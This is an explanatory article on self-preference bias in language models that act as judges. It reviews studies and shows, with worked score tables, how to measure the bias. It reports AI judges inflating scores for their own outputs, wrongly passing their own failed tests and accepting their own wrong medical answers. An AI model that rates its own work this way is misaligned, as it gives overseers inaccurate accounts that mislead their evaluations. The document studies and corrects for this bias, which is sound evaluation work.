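One might expect rubrics to stop models from favouring their own work, because a precise criterion leaves a judge little room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with twelve models from five companies, each acting as both author and judge.

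They used two sets of tasks with objective criteria. One has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". The other has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, where the judge must say whether the code would pass each test. A third set, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people, many of them subjective. No program can check these verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five of the judges as the reference.

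Their measure uses only the criteria that an output fails. It is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the average rate at which that judge wrongly passes failures by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5, for example, wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own code failed. Its average for models from other families was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20.

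Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On the programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On the simple instructions, eleven were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. One of those two, Qwen 3 235B, wrongly passed 80% of its own failures, compared with 62% of other models'.

GPT-5's ratio is so extreme partly because strong models make subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups, and to zero in the easiest one. It was still above 5 when they looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed. A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while judging, so this need not be favouritism in the ordinary sense.

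On the simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise choices than with rubrics or direct scores, which were about the same. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than asking about all of them together. The stronger bias in pairwise choices is a reason to have a judge assess its own plan separately and to leave pairwise comparisons involving that plan to other judges.

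On HealthBench, the researchers calculated how far each judge moved each model's overall score, after adjusting for the judge's severity. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, favoured itself most, by nearly 11 points out of 100. It also raised a larger Gemma model by more than 8 points and lowered GPT-5 by more than 12. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points, which could change the order of closely ranked leading models. Five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly too low. The reference vote included a model from every family, which probably hides some of the bias. Leaving out the judge's own family raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

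Self-preference was stronger for some subjects than others. For criteria about communication, being the author multiplied the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict by a further 6.5, though this estimate is very uncertain (range about 1.1 to 38). The factor was about 2 for emergency referrals and for global health, 1.5 for complex responses, and only 1.08 for criteria that describe a fault, where "yes" lowers the score. Criteria about completeness showed no further effect, which is encouraging for judging plans. Ansari and colleagues found that removing the rubric did not change self-preference in medical answers.

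Pombal and colleagues then tested three possible explanations:

- **Length.** On the programming problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 for a judge's shortest outputs to 5.3 for its longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on the simple instructions there was no clear trend. Longer outputs may simply be harder to check.
- **Familiarity.** The researchers measured how predictable each text was to the judge. If familiarity explained the bias, the ratio should be 1 among equally predictable texts. Among the most predictable ones it was still 1.48 for code, but 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 for the simple instructions. Judges had too few unpredictable outputs of their own to test the rest.
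- **Self-recognition.** The researchers asked nine of the judges whether they had written each output. For code that a judge claimed as its own, the ratio was 1.88, and for its own code that it did not claim, it was 0.72. The difference was smaller on HealthBench, at 1.01 against 0.78, and negligible for the simple instructions.

The code result fits the idea that recognition drives self-preference, though judges may again simply be claiming the work they rate highly.

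## Calculating self-preference from the scores

The scores from a review are easier to interpret in a table with one row per judge and one column per author. In this invented example, three models each wrote a plan and then scored all three plans blind from 1 to 10. The scores that judges gave their own plans are in bold.

| Judge | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 7 | 5 | 6.67 |
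| B | 7 | **8** | 5 | 6.67 |
| C | 6 | 6 | **5** | 5.67 |
| Plan's mean | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.33 |

Each score reflects the quality of the plan, the severity of the judge and any bonus the judge gives its own work. A measure of self-preference has to isolate that bonus, and the simplest measures fail because quality or severity also affects them.

In a real review, each cell should average the scores from several goals, because with only one goal, a judge's own plan may score a point higher by luck. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded 158,400 conversations they had produced about images, which comes to 14,400 per cell.

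### What the simple comparisons get wrong

The obvious calculation uses one judge's row of scores and subtracts its average score for the other plans from the score it gives its own. Judge A gives its own plan 8 and the other two an average of 6, a gap of +2. Judge B also has a gap of +2, while judge C gives its own plan 5 and the others an average of 6, a gap of −1. These gaps can reflect the quality of the plans as well as self-preference. All three judges put plan C last or joint last, so judge C's negative gap may only mean that it wrote a weak plan, not that it lacks self-preference. Similarly, a judge whose plan really is two points better than the others gets a gap of +2 by scoring accurately.

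Comparing scores down a column cancels out differences in plan quality, because every judge is scoring the same plan. Plan A gets 8 from judge A and an average of 6.5 from the other two, a difference of +1.5. The difference is also +1.5 for plan B, but 0 for plan C. This method doesn't correct for how severe each judge is. Judge C scores other models' plans a point lower than the other judges do, which hides the extra point it gives its own plan.

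*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found two mistakes in earlier research. Some studies compared a judge's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work, ignoring differences in quality. Others compared a judge's scores with human scores for the same work, ignoring the possibility that either the judge or the humans were more lenient overall.

Judges can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale, and the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart. All 12 correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so a good correlation with experts doesn't show that a judge is as severe as they are. Severity also changed, by up to 133 points, in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor. All the scores in a row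 should therefore come from the same version of the judge.

### Adjusting for severity

The simplest adjustment is to subtract each judge's mean from all its scores.

| Judge | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **+1.33** | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| B | +0.33 | **+1.33** | −1.67 |
| C | +0.33 | +0.33 | **−0.67** |

Comparing down the columns again gives +1.0 for all three judges. Judge C still scores its own plan below the other two, but the gap is one point smaller than in the scores from judges A and B.

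| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan minus other plans | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Own judge minus other judges | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Own judge minus other judges, after subtracting each judge's mean | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

*K-Bench* (2026) contains a real case like judge C. Nine models worked on 178 scientific tasks that users had submitted to a research platform, and three models judged the results from 0 to 10 with the names removed. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and the strictest judge. It gave its own work an average of 7.90, while the other two judges gave that work 8.20 and 8.01. On those numbers it looks slightly self-critical, but it scored the other eight models about a full point lower than the other judges did. *K-Bench* adjusts for this by subtracting one gap from another:

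self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's mean for the other models) − (other judges' score for that model − their mean for the other models)

The result is +0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and +0.11 for Grok 4.5, the other judge that was also a contestant. GPT-5.6 Sol won the final ranking by 0.42 points, about half of its +0.83.

The same kind of adjustment can also show that a judge's apparent self-preference is general leniency. In *DistressBench* (2026), three judges scored crisis-support replies by 25 models, and Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour its own work but was lenient with everyone. Its score for its own work was 0.009 lower than predicted from the average effects of each judge and each author. Other scores in the table differed from their predicted values by up to 0.058. A self-preference bonus no larger than these ordinary differences is weak evidence of bias.

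### Small panels

Subtracting the mean gave the right answer in the example only because all three judges had the same bias. Suppose that only judge A favours itself, so that judge B gives its own plan 7 and judge C gives its own plan 4. The method then reports +0.67 for judge A and +0.17 for each of the other two. Judge A's inflated score for its own plan raises its mean, so the method understates judge A's bias and reports a small bias for the two unbiased judges. With eight judges, the figures would be +0.88 and +0.02, so the errors would be much smaller.

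The *K-Bench* formula can err in the other direction. On the original example, it gives +1.5 for every judge because the other judges' averages include the inflated scores they gave themselves. *K-Bench* itself largely avoids this error because most of its nine contestants weren't judges.

A safer method for a small panel is to estimate severity and quality without using the diagonal. Judge A gave plan B a 7 and judge C gave it a 6. Judge B gave plan A a 7 and judge C gave it a 6, so judge C is one point more severe than the others. Judges A and B both gave plan C a 5, so an unbiased judge C should have given it a 4. It gave a 5, which again shows a one-point bonus. This method also gives the right answer when only one judge is biased.

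Scores from two judges that rate only their own and each other's plans are not enough to measure self-preference. If judge A gives its own plan 8 and judge B's plan 6, and judge B gives both plans 7, the scores fit two explanations equally well. The plans may be equally good, with judge A favouring its own by two points, or judge A's plan may be two points better, with judge B inflating its own plan to a tie.

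Plans by a third model can be used to estimate how much more severe one judge is than the other, because neither judge is from that model's family. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, the Claude judge scored DeepSeek's plans 0.12 points higher than the ChatGPT judge did, which gives a rough estimate of the difference in severity. After adjustment for this difference, the ChatGPT judge scored ChatGPT's plans 0.15 points higher than the Claude judge did, and the Claude judge scored Claude's plans 0.03 points lower than the ChatGPT judge did. With only eight projects, neither number is evidence of family preference.

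*IndoNutriQA* (2026) used the same approach with answers to nutrition questions. GPT-4o-mini scored models from other companies 0.186 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and the gap was 0.125 points larger for OpenAI's models. That increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), because the test included only four OpenAI systems.

### Judges that bunch their scores

Subtracting a judge's mean score corrects for a judge that always scores a point too low, but not for one that keeps its scores too close together and so scores weak plans too high and strong plans too low.

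GPT-OSS 120B was one of three judges in *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow complicated instructions. It gave itself a pass rate of 62.0%, while the other two judges gave it an average of 59.2%. But it also scored two unrelated weak models 3.0 and 3.9 points higher than the other judges did, and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, 3.4 points lower. *ComplexIF* attributes this pattern to bunching, where a judge scores models closer together, and finds no clear sign of self-preference.

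Subtracting the judge's mean would make its apparent bias slightly larger, because it was a little severe on average. A better check is to fit a line that predicts its scores for the other 13 models from the other judges' scores. The line predicts 60.3% for the judge's own work, 1.7 points below the score it gave. No other model is more than 0.8 points from the line. The bunching of the judge's scores therefore explains part of the gap, but the judge may still have a small self-preference that the published comparison missed.

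### Fitting everything at once

With several goals, repeated scoring and some missing scores, it is easier to estimate everything together in a mixed-effects model. This one adds a term, b, to the simpler formula for story constraints:

score = baseline + judge + author + plan + (β + b) × own + error

As before, β is the average self-preference, and "own" is 1 for a judge's own plan and 0 otherwise. The new term b is how far a particular judge's self-preference is from that average. In the invented example, β is 1, every b is 0, judge C is one point more severe than the others, and plans A and B are two points better than plan C. Those values reproduce all nine scores exactly.

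The model is "mixed" because it estimates β directly but treats the judges, authors and plans as samples from larger groups. Treating them as samples pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the average, and prevents repeated scores for one plan from counting as independent evidence about its author. Leaving out b can make the result look too certain, which is why Chae and colleagues found a clear average self-preference on story constraints only when they assumed every judge had the same self-preference.

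Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a related model but get their measure of quality from outside the panel. Leaving out a term for the scoring criterion, it is:

judge's score = baseline + severity + slope × reference score + self-preference + family preference + error

The slope is estimated separately for each judge, so the statistical model can handle judges whose scores are bunched together. Nine older language models wrote and judged 5,364 chat answers and summaries, and the reference score was the average of three trained human raters' scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own work too high, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also favoured work from their own family. Llama 3 8B scored its own work too low. The effects were small, but the top models were so close that a bias of about 0.02 could change their order.

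This method assumes that human raters and model judges share other tastes, such as how much they like long answers. If a judge likes length more than the humans do, and also writes long answers, the estimate of its self-preference will be too high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested the effect of length separately and found almost no difference in their estimates. They also replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the families they were analysing, and the main results held. That is encouraging for people who review plans without the money for human raters, though the new reference scores still came from language models.

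### Dropping a judge's own scores

Ignoring the diagonal and ranking the plans on the remaining scores can favor a severe judge's plan, though it seems simpler. In the example, plan A leads plan C by 2 points when all the scores count. Without the judges' scores for their own plans, plan A averages 6.5 and plan C averages 5, so the lead shrinks to 1.5 points. Plan C gains because judge C, who is severe, no longer scores it but still scores plan A.

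Adding one point to judge C's remaining scores corrects for its severity and restores the lead to 2. The size of that correction must come from plans that the judges have in common. Subtracting each judge's average would not change the lead, because all three averages are 6 once the diagonal is removed. Judge C's average matches the others despite its severity because it no longer scores the weakest plan.

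Dropping a judge's scores for itself also doesn't correct its scores for rivals. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's score for itself would increase its lead over Claude Opus 5 from 0.42 to 0.49 points, because GPT-5.6 Sol is its own strictest judge. Adjusting for severity would then cut the lead to about 0.15. Both of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 first, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low score for Claude Opus 5 decided the winner, though it may have had good reasons for that score.

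Severity matters less in a large panel. Margalit and colleagues ranked 12 models without using self-scores (each model's scores of itself), and adjusting for severity moved no model by more than one place. Their results also support excluding self-scores. On a set of factual questions with known answers, the correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for scores from other models and 0.54 for self-scores.

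### Three measures from one set of judgments

Ansari and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of self-preference under blind cross-model judging in a paper dated September 2026. Their judges scored and ranked every answer, so the researchers could calculate three measures from the same judgments. In the formulas, J is the number of judges, Q is the number of questions, and r(k, j) and s(k, j) are the rank and score that judge k gives model j's answer. Rank 1 is best, and the sums run over every judge k except j.

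Answer Rank Bias = [Σ r(k, j)] / (J − 1) − r(j, j)

Answer Score Bias = s(j, j) − [Σ s(k, j)] / (J − 1)

Own-Answer Win Rate = (number of times judge j ranks its own answer above a competitor's) / [Q × (J − 1)]

The first two are calculated for each question and then averaged. Positive values mean that a judge rates its own answer more favorably than the other judges do.

Answer Score Bias is a column comparison, so a judge's severity can distort it. Own-Answer Win Rate uses only the judge's own row, so it can't distinguish a biased judge from a good author. Answer Rank Bias avoids both problems because every judge ranks the same answers, and strict and lenient judges have the same number of ranks to assign. Ansari and colleagues made it their main measure for this reason.

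Ranks have a weakness too, because a judge can have a clear bias in its scores that doesn't appear in its ranks. In the invented example, if judge C's tie between plans A and B counts as rank 1.5 for each, Answer Rank Bias is +0.75 for judges A and B and 0 for judge C. Judge C's result is 0 because plan C is so far behind that an extra point doesn't change its rank.

### What Ansari and colleagues found

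The study used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Across the 620 clinical questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The largest possible difference was seven positions. The average ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and overall rankings.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answer | Average rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias (0–5 scale) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
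|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
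| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures often give different results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them far higher, as one would expect from a harsh judge with a strong self-preference. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers near the top, so a win rate alone would make them look unbiased, but they still ranked those answers higher than the other judges did.

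The ranking of judges from most to least biased depends partly on how much room each judge had to move its own answers up. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its Answer Rank Bias could hardly have been higher than +1. It reached +0.97 by putting itself first almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room, so the table doesn't show that its underlying bias was three times as strong as Claude Opus 5's.

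Part of the 1.22 positions also comes from the other judges' self-preference. A judge that ranks its own answer higher has to rank other answers lower, so each answer gets slightly worse ranks from the other judges than it would without bias. With eight judges, this accounts for about an eighth of the total, or 0.15 positions.

Judges also ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher (1.23 to 1.31) than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes models judging themselves, so it can't show separately whether judges favour their siblings. The size of the figure suggests that they do. Each family has two judges and two answers, so a model is judging itself in half of the four pairings. If judges were neutral towards their siblings, the family figure should have been only about 0.6. Assuming that all the pairings count equally, the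 advantage is roughly 1.4 positions for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

The result was much the same under other conditions. On 100 questions without a rubric, the average bias was +1.26 (1.16 to 1.36), and Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge that no longer showed a clear effect. The judges chose the same top answer with and without the rubric 87% of the time. On 200 questions, showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 (−0.148 to −0.040), perhaps because they corrected for self-preference. Among individual judges, the drop was clear only for Claude Opus 5.

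Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and a separate model played the patient. The judges saw the first two, four, six or all eight turns. The average bias was smaller than for single answers, between +0.53 and +0.62 positions, and showed no clear trend with length. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate fell from 73% to 30%. As a judge, Qwen still placed its own consultations higher than the other judges did at every length. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from the tests on single answers.

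The results came out before physicians had finished checking the answers blind. The study therefore shows that judges disagree in their own favour, but not which judges are medically right. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been correct about some answers that the other judges ranked lower. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged once under each condition, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs.

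### A bias that every judge shares

None of these comparisons can detect a bias that every judge shares. If all three judges in the invented example added a point to plan A because they liked its polished layout, the severity-adjusted method would still give each of them +1.0, and plan A would look better. *IndoNutriQA* acknowledges this limit for styles that both of its judges might prefer. Adding more model judges or reversing the order of the texts doesn't solve the problem, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. Detecting a shared bias requires a reference from outside the panel, such as expert scores or measured results.

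## Telling self-preference apart from better plans and poor judging

ChatGPT, judging blind, might rank its own plan for the inflation project first for several reasons. The plan may be the best of the three. It may contain an error in the equations that ChatGPT misses because it makes the same error when checking them. ChatGPT may favour plans with a fallback, so it includes one in its own plan and ranks such plans higher. Or it may favour wording that is familiar to it, or that it recognises as its own. Comparing ranks between judges, as Ansari and colleagues did with medical answers, can show that ChatGPT places the plan higher than the other judges do, but not why.

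Each explanation predicts something different about how the judge will behave elsewhere.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The work is better | Outside reviewers prefer it too | Compare the verdict with an answer key, experts or an outside panel |
| The judge can't see the mistake | It makes the same mistake when it does the task again | Compare how it treats its own errors and other models' errors |
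| The judge writes and judges by the same standard | It also rewards other models' work that meets this standard | Find similar work by other authors |
| The text is familiar | It also rewards other texts that it finds predictable | Compare equally predictable texts |
| The judge recognises its own work | Its score depends on who it takes the author to be | Change the label, or the judge's ability to recognise its work |

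### Comparing the judge with an outside measure of quality

Questions with known answers give the cleanest test of whether the judge's own work is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Using the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, they calculated two rates:

legitimate self-preference = (own answer chosen and right) / (own answer chosen)

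harmful self-preference = (own answer chosen but wrong) / (own answer wrong)

On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, it was right to do so 97% of the time (legitimate self-preference). But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (harmful self-preference). On factual questions, the harmful rate was 73%.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason. These models are usually right when they favour themselves, but that is weak evidence that they judge well. Suppose a strong model and its rival differ on 100 problems, and the strong model is right on 95 of them. If it always picks its own answer without reading either, its legitimate rate is 95%, but its harmful rate is 100% because it also picks itself on all five problems it got wrong. Chen and colleagues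 also found that better problem-solvers were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Some of that correlation would appear even if every judge always voted for itself, because the better solvers would be right more often. In a review of plans by several leading models, no model is likely to be so far ahead of the others that voting for itself is usually correct.

Chat answers, like plans, have no answer key. Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three outside models instead, which they call the gold judgment. None of the three came from the same family as the judges under test. The measure of self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. In theory, this equals the average over all questions of

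σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where δ is how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning in the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers are equally good and b is 1, the judge picks its own 73% of the time instead of 50%, a difference of 23 points. If its own answer is much better, with a δ of 3, the same bias only raises the figure from 95% to 98%. A small difference can therefore hide a strong bias when one author is far ahead.

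Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. These two figures alone would suggest that one of the models slightly favoured itself, but they don't show which. The outside reference, a gold judgment of 54.5%, suggests that Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

The gold judgment is only as reliable as the models that produce it. On 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model, the large model's answer won 63% of the time with human annotators and 66% of the time under the gold judgment. However, the human and gold judgments matched on only 74 of the pairs. Plans may be even harder to judge, given the weak agreement between models and experts in the study by Goel and colleagues.

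### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to rule out quality is to use only pairs in which neither answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 everyday prompts from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them all from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Every model then judged its own answers against equal ones, and pairs of equal answers by other models, in both orders:

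bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it picks a preselected answer both times

On this measure, eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were near zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself most, at 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

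A self-preference result near zero can mean that a judge has little bias or that its choices are too unstable to reveal any. DeepSeek-V3-0324 picked its own answer in both orders in 39.5% of pairs, against a baseline of 37.1%, so it had stable preferences and little sign of bias. Llama 3.2 3B had 0.7% on both measures because its choice almost always changed with the order of the answers, so its result doesn't show that it is fair. Yang and colleagues recommend trusting only judges that pick the better answer in at least 80% of easy pairs.

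The pairs are also only roughly equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 points on just over half of the answers, a larger gap than the study allows between answers it treats as equal. Three human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult pairs.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one will pick its own answer in every pair that includes it. In pairs by two other models, the preselected answer is the longer one about half the time, so the baseline is about 0.5. The judge therefore gets a bias of about +0.5, although it would have made the same choices if another model had written its answers. The subtraction corrects for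 judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but it still counts a general preference as self-preference when the judge's own answers fit that preference.

### Separating self-preference from poor judging

A judge that can't tell good work from bad can look very biased. In the gold-judgment study, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the gold judgment did. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 2.1 points. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if they should win only 8% of the time, the difference is 42 points without any favouritism.

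Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a test for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or outside judges. They measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replace that answer with another model's, which also lost to the reference, and measure again:

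excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. It picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time, an excess of −0.2 points. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own losing answers 62.0% of the time and other models' losing answers 42.7% of the time, an excess of 19.3 points. Llama 3.2 3B had an excess of −12.6 points on the same questions.

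In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of both Chen groups. Two of their figures, 51% and 89.6%, are easy to misread because the descriptions vary across the paper. In the abstract, they write that 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most self-preference survived the test. In the plain-language summary, they write that the sign of true self-preference is missing from 89.6% of reported instances. In the body, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty and leave 10.4% as the excess.

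The results support the description in the body of the paper. They cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset, and the excess is still significant in 28 of them, or 52%. The 51% is therefore almost certainly a share of these combinations, and the word "examples" is misleading. The 89.6% is an average percentage drop. For Qwen2.5 72B on factual questions, the drop from 62.0% to 19.3 points is 69%. The average drop is almost exactly 89.6% across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries, and about 93% across all 54.

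The 90% drop is an average, and it doesn't show how much of any particular judge's self-preference is an illusion. Judges with a negative excess pull the average up because their drops are more than 100%. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average drop was about 75%. The correction also changes which judges look worst. On code, Qwen2.5 72B went from one of the lowest rates to the highest excess, at 10.3 points.

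The substitute answer may be wrong in a more obvious way than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and by using only models of similar ability. The results were consistent but less precise. This is harder to rule out on open-ended tasks because two answers can both lose to a third by very different margins.

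They also retested a popular remedy, having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that this made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but with the new baseline the benefit was inconsistent. On mathematics, reasoning raised Qwen2.5 14B's excess from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Reasoning may help a judge with hard questions in general without making it fairer to other models' answers.

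### Mistakes that the judge makes twice

A judge may also accept its own errors more often than other models' errors because it repeats them while checking. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical image questions. Six small models answered the questions, and each then judged wrong answers from all six, one at a time and in a fresh session, without being told which model wrote them.

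All six judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. A model that misreads an image the same way twice will approve its first reading even without favouritism, and hiding the author's name can't prevent this mistake.

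Their effect is much larger than the average excess Roytburg and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the medical judges saw a single answer, while Roytburg's judges saw the losing answer next to a better one. A better answer can expose an error the judge would otherwise repeat. The models and tasks also differed, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

More specific checks helped a little. Jin and colleagues had the model turn each disputed answer into a narrow question about the image, then answer that question without being told which verdict its answer would support. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. To check a plan in a similar way, one might ask the model whether step 2 produces the data that step 4 needs, instead of whether the plan is sound.

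Models seem much less likely to keep their errors once somebody offers a repair. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts from four mid-tier models. Each draft broke a simple instruction, such as one to write everything in capitals. For each draft, they found a small edit that fixed the problem and used a program to confirm the fix. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family decided whether to accept it in a new conversation.

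The authoring models rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no detectable self-preference. The authoring models cited a fault in the edit for 38 of their 39 rejections. In one case, the edit added a required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guey and Bougault can't exclude an effect smaller than about 13 points, and the comparison depends on which model was the outsider. Outsiders rejected only 9% of the edits to GPT-4o mini's drafts but 44% of the edits to Llama's, while each model rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits to its own drafts. The edits were also small and easy to verify, and a model might accept a corrected date in its plan but still reject an edit that replaces its method.

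The medical study and the editing study are compatible because the judge in the medical study had to find its own mistake, while in the editing study somebody had already found the mistake and supplied a correction. A blind review of plans is closer to the medical study, because nobody tells the judges where the mistakes are.

### The same standard for writing and judging

A model that puts caution first will probably write a cautious plan and then give it a high score. The same judge should also reward a cautious plan by another author, so this isn't favouritism towards an author. It can still distort a review if the judge gives caution more weight than the goal requires. Blinding doesn't help because the preference is for the plan's content.

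An experiment by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The models then gave their own answers win rates 2.1 and 1.1 points above the gold judgment, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the standard versions, which their makers had trained on different data. Models that learn from the same examples may come to write and judge alike, so they have less to disagree about. But their texts probably also became harder to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't rule out familiarity or recognition.

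Scores on separate criteria can help identify a shared standard. In the blind test with story constraints by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 2.28 points higher than other models' on coherence but 1.04 points lower on originality. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern, at +1.94 and −0.28. A judge that simply added points to its own work would probably score it higher on every criterion. These two models seem to have chosen constraints that fit together well, at some expense to originality, and their scores reflected that. The differences are not adjusted for quality, though.

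The people running a plan review could check whether the extra points a judge gives its own plan all come from one criterion. If they all come from completeness, for example, the judges may disagree about how much detail the plan needs, and the people who set the goal can settle that disagreement. If the points are spread evenly over criteria on which outside reviewers see no advantage, the judge more likely has a general preference for its own plan.

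Yang and colleagues also had the most biased judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. A majority vote limits how much a strong preference on one criterion can affect the result.

### Recognised and familiar text

The idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news summaries. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries by a wider margin than human readers, who chose them over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%.

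To test whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries increased almost linearly as it got better at recognising them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or judging length, fell on the same line.

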